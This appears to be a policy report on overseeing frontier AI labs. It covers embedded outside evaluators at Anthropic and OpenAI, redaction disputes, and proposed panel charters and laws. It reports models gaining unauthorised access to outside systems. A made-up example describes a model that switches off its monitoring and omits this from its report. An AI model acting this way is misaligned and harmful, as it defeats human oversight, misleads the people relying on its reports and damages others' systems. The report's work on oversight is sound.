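| Mandate | Review plans for dangerous capabilities | Decide on severe risks | Decide whether to deploy high-risk models | Reduce assigned risks |
| Access | As insiders | As insiders | As insiders | As insiders |
| Publication | No independent right known | No independent right known | No independent right known | No independent right known |
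| Power to refuse | Councils can withhold approval of a plan | Senior managers can hold back a model | Executives can hold back a model | No separate veto known |
| Who can remove members | Presumably management | Presumably management | Presumably the board or senior executives | Presumably management |

Internal reviewers like these may well turn models down, and an employee whom the chief executive trusts can sometimes stop a project faster than any committee. But outsiders would rarely hear about either. Competition also limits what any one company's safeguards can achieve. Kolter's committee can halt OpenAI's models but not those of its competitors. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, Jackson worried that Anthropic might take advantage of the delay, and that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had strong reasons to ignore safety concerns and catch up.

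## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Safety committees at frontier labs learn about a model mostly from the company's own staff. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators from independent organisations work on site and examine some of the evidence themselves. They do the job of an oversight body, but they work under contracts with the companies, and no law gives them any powers.

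Anthropic and OpenAI promised access to outside evaluators after a summer in which both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier lab to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*), and committed Anthropic to it immediately. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

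Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, points out that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during development, so testing the final version couldn't have caught the problem. Such tests also can't show how well a company monitors its agents or how its staff respond to a warning.

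### What each company agreed to

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave equipment, workspace and access to internal tools to six employees of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. The tools are roughly the ones Anthropic's own risk assessors use, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

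Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports but can require redactions in categories fixed in advance. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that these categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators, though they have less access and narrower rights to publish.

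OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, each with a limited task:

- **Apollo Research** is examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
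- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems a fair description.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four questions about subversion | OpenAI's alignment tests |
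| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Redaction | Categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |

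Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also ask the evaluators to delay publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

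The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and Apollo's argument for working inside companies is largely that models can be dangerous before release. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release. Transluce can also take complaints about access or redactions directly to the committee.

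Neither METR at Anthropic nor Transluce takes payment from the company it examines. Both get free computing power and could hardly do the work without it. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz still welcomed the pilot as a voluntary step with credible partners. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

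### METR's October review

On 20 October METR published a review of one part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning failure to behave as intended.

Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that its tests were very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. It added that if these claims were wrong, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment.

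Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did not use the new access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. They had agreed to do the review under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to small changes but did not alter any conclusions.

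The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

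The review supports Anthropic's conclusion but rejects much of the argument for it. This matters because limited capability stops being reassuring as models improve, while good monitoring might still help. No change to Anthropic's monitoring is publicly credited to the review.

### More access, more redactions

On 5 November, METR published its first report from inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and put in the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

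METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

The public could not check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

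Earlier in the year, METR had run a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from the exceptions it states, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Deeper access may give an evaluator more material that a company wants to keep secret. But the topic may matter as much as the depth of access, because a rival could make better use of details about Anthropic's research speed than of details about its safety tests.

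The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public report in August, Anthropic said the acceleration from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, the company said it had plausibly passed that mark, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

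Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask why the report had been redacted. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later and refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret evidence in private, but Byrne's committee could not.

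### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had already used METR as an outside investigator after the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives both sides of the dispute.

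OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared or with whom.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that the three argued that working with outside safety groups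 was part of their roles.

These accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job includes talking to METR can still tell it something that company rules forbid them to share, and a company can use a real breach as an excuse to remove someone troublesome. Without the messages or the findings of OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell whether either happened.

The effect on other employees may be the same whoever was right. The three wrote that they feared the communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. An engineer who wants to warn an evaluator now knows that a colleague says he lost his job over how he talked to one. Unless OpenAI explains what was allowed, it is safest for that engineer to say little.

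That would hurt evaluators badly, because they rely on insiders to tell them where to look. A company can hold hundreds of millions of transcripts of its models' activity, and an evaluator with six weeks can read very few of them. An employee may know which alert nobody followed up, or which test the team stopped trusting. As in the British detainee inquiry, documents alone may not explain why people acted as they did.

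Under OpenAI's new terms, Apollo can't publish information based on such conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstandings, and if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that. But asking for an attestation means telling OpenAI what Apollo has heard, which in a small team could reveal who said it.

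### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likened the METR team to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. Both groups work among the staff, read internal records and ask questions, but they have very different powers.

An American bank examiner can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The regulator can then fine the bank, order it to change a practice or remove its executives, and the bank can't make the examiners leave. If METR finds a serious problem at Anthropic, it can tell the company and, within the redaction rules, the public. SE Gyges argued in September that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication in its published terms, which addresses part of that complaint, but the right to publish is much less useful to an evaluator that has lost its access.

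Examiners also have clearer standards. They can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. For this reason, Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. The redactions in METR's November report are a problem for this approach, because readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question that experts disagree about how to assess.

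The evaluators do have an advantage over bank examiners in being freer to publish their findings. Bank examination reports are normally confidential, so the public may learn of a problem only after the bank is in trouble. Legal powers also do not guarantee good supervision. Resident examiners worked at Wells Fargo while its staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, and the examiners' agency later concluded that it had acted too slowly.

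SE Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's record is better than this suggests, because it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public. In May, for example, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Yet METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, both in that review and again in October and November. It gave reasons each time, but nobody has yet seen what happens when METR tells a company that a model is too dangerous to keep using.

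### Changes so far

No company is publicly known to have stopped a training run, delayed a release or added a safeguard because of an embedded evaluator. The OpenAI pilots are too new to judge, since Transluce's access was due to begin only in early December.

Anthropic revised its written claims during earlier reviews. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version it received on 3 March. The timing suggests that METR's comments contributed to the revision. METR still published the summary of its first review, so readers could see what it had thought before the revision. In May, it again expected Anthropic to update a public report after a review.

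Anthropic's decision to let METR in also seems to have influenced OpenAI. Mowshowitz describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's, and two months later OpenAI signed its four agreements. But OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had promised to work with outside evaluators, so it might have signed something similar without Anthropic's example.

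The best-documented effect came before METR had published anything from inside Anthropic. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January.

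Anthropic told everyone affected and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, which turned up no other cases of similar or worse severity. Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the fourth incident, because they had to prepare the records for someone else to read. The company had already published its account of the incidents and had no announced plan to search again, so it might never have found this one without METR's involvement.

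## Terms for a panel that could change a frontier lab's decisions

METR can warn the public about a problem at Anthropic, but it can't make the company wait. A lab could give a panel that power by contract, and the cases suggest what the contract should contain. Some evidence supports each of the terms below, but no lab is known to have tried them together.

### Seven draft terms

1. The lab tells the panel at least 30 days before it starts a large training run, lets staff or AI agents use a new model internally, or releases one. SACMILL could influence decisions on police weapons because each new weapon needed a ruling, whereas nobody asked the Ministry of Defence's ethics panel about any weapon.
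2. Members and their staff can read any relevant paper, test the model and question any employee, and the lab promises not to punish people for answering. The British detainee inquiry had 40,000 documents but ended because the government withheld witnesses.
3. The panel employs its own technical staff. The West Midlands volunteers received figures showing that a model's precision had fallen, and their minutes record no comment on it.
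4. The panel can delay each step once, for up to 30 days. If it doesn't answer within a week of receiving complete papers, the lab can go ahead. The Dutch review board meets a similar timetable for about 96% of requests.
5. Only the company's board of directors can override a delay, by a recorded vote with written reasons. Boris Johnson left Julian Lewis on the Intelligence and Security Committee when removing him would have required a public vote.
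6. The panel publishes its findings within 60 days of its decision. The lab can redact only categories fixed in advance, and an outside arbiter settles disputes. Johnson could hold back the Russia report for nine months because the law set no deadline.
7. Members serve fixed terms, stay until their successors arrive and lose their seats only for misconduct or incapacity. Three dismissals left the US privacy board without a quorum.

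The trigger in the first term needs a definition the lab can't easily get around. Police kept SACMILL from reviewing irritant sprays by classing them as protective equipment, and a lab could similarly call a new model an "update" or a "research preview". A threshold based on computing power or test results would be harder to avoid.

A 30-day delay is much weaker than the Dutch board's veto, but a lab is more likely to accept it. It can also be enough to change a decision, as it was when Theresa May waited for the test results on the water cannon.

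The protection against dismissal might work better in a company than it has in the US government. A similar rule failed to keep Rebecca Slaughter in her seat on the Federal Trade Commission, but her case depended on the president's constitutional powers. Company directors have no such powers, so a dismissed panel member could sue under the contract.

### One fault, two charters

In a made-up example, a lab finishes its last tests on day 0 and plans to release a model on day 10. The tests run the model as an agent on a simulated company network. In 6 of 200 runs (3%), the model switches off the program monitoring it and leaves this out of its report. Engineers write a fix by day 2 and rerun the test 50 times without a failure.

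Fifty clean runs are fairly weak evidence that the fix worked. If it had done nothing, the chance of seeing no failures would still be 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. With 200 clean runs, the chance would be about 0.2%. The lab needs time for the extra runs and for a different test, in case the model has only learned to pass this one.

Charter A uses the terms of the Ministry of Defence's panel: quarterly meetings, papers sent 48 hours ahead and no publication. The next meeting is on day 45, so members first read about the fault on day 43, by which time customers have been using the model for 33 days. Members can recommend more tests, but they can't tell anyone outside the company that they did.

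A conscientious chief executive might call a special meeting on day 5. Members would have two days to read the lab's summary, which could truthfully state that the fixed model had passed all 50 runs. Without staff of their own, they might not ask how much 50 runs could prove.

Charter B has the seven terms. The lab told the panel about the planned release on day −20, so the panel's staff have worked with the model for almost three weeks when they see the six failures on day 0. On day 2 they point out that the 50 runs are weak evidence. The panel votes for a delay on day 3, and the lab can't release the model before day 33 unless the panel lifts the delay or the directors override it. During the delay, both teams can run hundreds of tests, including some that the lab's engineers didn't design.

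| | Charter A | Charter B |
|---|---|---|
| Panel learns of the fault | Day 43, or day 3 if the lab calls a special meeting | Day 0 |
| Evidence it can use | The lab's summary | The model, the test records and the staff who ran the tests |
| Earliest release | Day 10 | Day 33, unless the panel lifts the delay or the directors override it |
| Public learns of the fault | After a leak or an accident, if at all | By day 63 |
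| Who answers for ignoring the panel | Nobody in particular | Each director who voted to override |

Suppose the directors override the panel on day 4 because a competitor is about to launch. The model comes out on day 10, but the panel's report may not appear until day 63, more than seven weeks later. A safer rule would require the lab to announce an override before the release and let the full report follow.

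The charters also change what it costs to ignore the panel. A lab that cared only about money would go ahead with the release if:

*D* > *p* × *w* × *L* + *R*

Here *D* is the net cost of waiting, *p* is the chance of a serious incident, and *w* is the chance that the public would then learn that the panel had warned the lab. *L* is the extra loss from lawsuits and departing customers if the public learned of the warning, and *R* is the cost of having to announce an override.

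Suppose waiting costs $300 million, the chance of an incident is 5% and the extra loss would be $4 billion. Under Charter A, *R* is zero and *w* might be 10%, so ignoring the panel has an expected cost of $20 million. Under Charter B, *w* is 100% and *R* might be $150 million, so the expected cost rises to $350 million and the lab waits. If waiting cost $500 million, the lab would release the model under either charter. Publication makes ignoring the panel more expensive, but that won't be enough to delay the release of a sufficiently valuable product.

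Charter B is also riskier for members, because a panel that delayed a harmless model would have to publish its mistaken reasons. Under Charter A, the only strong action members can take is to resign, and they may not be free to say why.

Similar pressure has been reported at OpenAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report based on company emails. The Times reported that executives called for faster model testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks, and that staff concerns about security went unheeded months before the attack on Hugging Face.

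### The options in the 2023 paper

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier's *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) set out many of these options before the labs had built most of their current structures. It divides the design of a board into five questions: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. It recommends no single design, because most of the answers depend on the company.

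Several of their preferences match the seven terms. They think a board should be able to remove a member only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for the substance of a decision. They also see advantages in making the board a separate legal entity, since a contract can then bind the company, though the worst legal consequence of a breach would be having to pay for it.

Their ideas would improve the draft in two places. First, it could add a term on funding, which the seven terms don't mention. Meta funds its Oversight Board's $20 million annual budget through a trust, which it pays into several years ahead, so it can't easily punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the next budget. Second, it could change how directors override the panel. Schuett and colleagues suggest that directors might need the same majority as the ethics board had. If a panel voted six to one for a delay,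 a company with seven directors would then need six of them to overrule it.

The paper is less specific about timing. It treats the decision to deploy a model as the key moment, but the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing, is a good reason for a panel to start its review earlier. It mentions publicity as one source of pressure, along with resignations, staff protests and shareholder activism, but sets no deadline for publishing. It also warns that a company's other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board. A lab should therefore have to finish and sign its own assessment before it sees the panel's.

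Schuett and colleagues expected many companies to oppose a board with binding powers. This was a little too pessimistic, because OpenAI has since given a committee the power to halt releases, though most of that committee's members are the company's own directors.

### Where the comparison with states fails

Many of the government panels that got results had a legislature's backing. Congress ordered JASON's review of plutonium pits, and senators used the privacy board's findings in debates. A company has no legislature. The nearest substitutes are a state attorney general, a trust that elects directors, a large customer or the company's own staff, and each has power over only some decisions. Employees forced Google to close its advisory council, but employees who own shares may be less eager to delay a profitable model.

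Companies also compete on speed. A lab that waits 30 days may lose customers to a competitor that has no panel. An intelligence agency that waits a week for approval may lose track of a target, but it won't lose its budget to another agency. The best reason to put such terms into law is that every lab would then face the same risk of delay.

Directors who hold back a model reduce the income of the shareholders they work for, and often the value of their own shares.

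In some ways, a company can set up a panel more easily than a state can. It can sign a contract without waiting for legislation, and its secrets are mostly commercial, so panel members usually don't need government clearance to see them.

### Laws that could back a panel

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines the company | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No regular examiner | Nobody under this law |
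| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with a planned start in January 2027 | A new state office | Nobody under this law |
| EU AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers due from August 2026 | The EU's AI Office, with alerts from a scientific panel | The European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill, not passed | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December, not passed | Independent verifiers | The Commerce Department, through licensing |
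| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary |

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, tip-offs and the attorney general's own suspicions.

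A panel that published its findings would help to fill this gap. If a lab wrote the panel's charter into the framework it publishes under SB 53, breaking the charter would probably violate state law. This is the easiest legal backing to get, since it needs no new legislation. But the lab could rewrite its framework as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days, and a $1 million penalty is far less than a delayed release would cost.

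SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the authority to act. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so the law may not protect an employee who talks to METR. The promise in the second draft term would have to provide that protection.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, while California allows 15 days for most. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the same pattern across American states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

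The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the draft terms. It provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a serious risk. The European Commission can then demand documents, test the model, and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. The panel has no veto, but unlike the Axon board, it has a formal way to alert a body that does.

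Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when a company can't find qualified evaluators. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a lab uses only internally.

### The federal bills

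According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious proposals were before Congress in early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill on 23 July, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. That version's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is not formally on the revised bill from the Democrat Lori Trahan. The July version divided the checking between two outside bodies, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. A licensed verifier would judge whether the company's safety framework was good enough if followed, and an auditor would certify that the company was following it. MI5's breaches of its own safeguards showed why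 this split is sensible.

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, only roughly five companies would have needed a verifier under the July threshold of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would make the regulator an approval body, whose consent a company would need before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three, but point out that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its sponsors also plan civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

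None of the three is likely to pass soon. Bills that don't become law by early January lapse with the outgoing Congress, and President Trump opposed federal legislation as recently as September, according to Duball.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft bill of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Labs could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

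The fault in the two-charter example probably wouldn't meet that standard. A model that switches off its monitoring in 3% of simulated runs is worrying, but nobody could show that 50 people were in imminent danger. Even if Congress passed such a law, a panel with a short delay would be useful for serious faults below the legal threshold.

For now, the labs have only promised to act. In a White House accord signed in September, six companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told senators that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech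 companies will allow them to".

A legal mandate would not by itself produce competent examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to a June draft of federal legislation because it relied on testing methods and certified assessors that didn't exist yet. The institute feared that Congress would cancel state laws before replacements existed. The December bills avoid that danger, but the shortage of examiners remains. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The government's testing centre has a budget of only $15 million, which Third Way considers too small for systematic assessments (*Check Before Launch*).

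### Objections to the terms

Labs will object first to the delay. Much of the panel's work can happen alongside other checks, so it need not add any time. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a federal scheme under which companies can submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release, the same notice that the panel would get. A delay over a fault found in the last week would still cost the lab money. It could also harm the public, for example if the new model fixed a security problem in the old one. The directors could give that harm as their reason for an override.

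Leaks are a fair concern too, since anyone who can examine a model is a target for thieves and foreign spies. The panel's staff could work on the lab's computers, much as METR's staff use Anthropic's equipment, and take no copies away. A dozen more people would add little risk at a company where hundreds of employees already have similar access, though a leak from the panel would damage the panel far more than the lab.

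It is harder to stop a lab from choosing members who will agree with it. The American Psychological Association's task force had written rules and a respectable purpose, but the choice of members largely determined its conclusions. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee appoint the first members and that the panel choose later ones itself. The committee would need some members whom the lab hadn't picked, perhaps nominated by scientific academies or a state attorney general. Panel members should also serve a single term, so that nobody has to please the company to be reappointed. None of this would remove the friendships and job prospects that connect most AI safety experts to the labs.

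Finally, directors may say that the law doesn't let them hand over their decisions. Schuett and colleagues also thought there might be legal limits on how much power a company could transfer. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law makes directors responsible for managing the company. Since 2024 it has given companies more room to sign contracts that restrict their directors, but only with shareholders. A panel's powers might therefore be easier to defend legally if it owned a share, as Anthropic's trust does. The override also helps, because the directors keep the final decision and the panel can only delay it.

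Directors' legal duties can also give them reason to set up a panel and heed its warnings. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, for allegedly having no board-level system to monitor food safety. A panel would give a lab's directors such a system for model safety. If they ignored the panel's written warnings without good reason, they would find it much harder to defend themselves in court.
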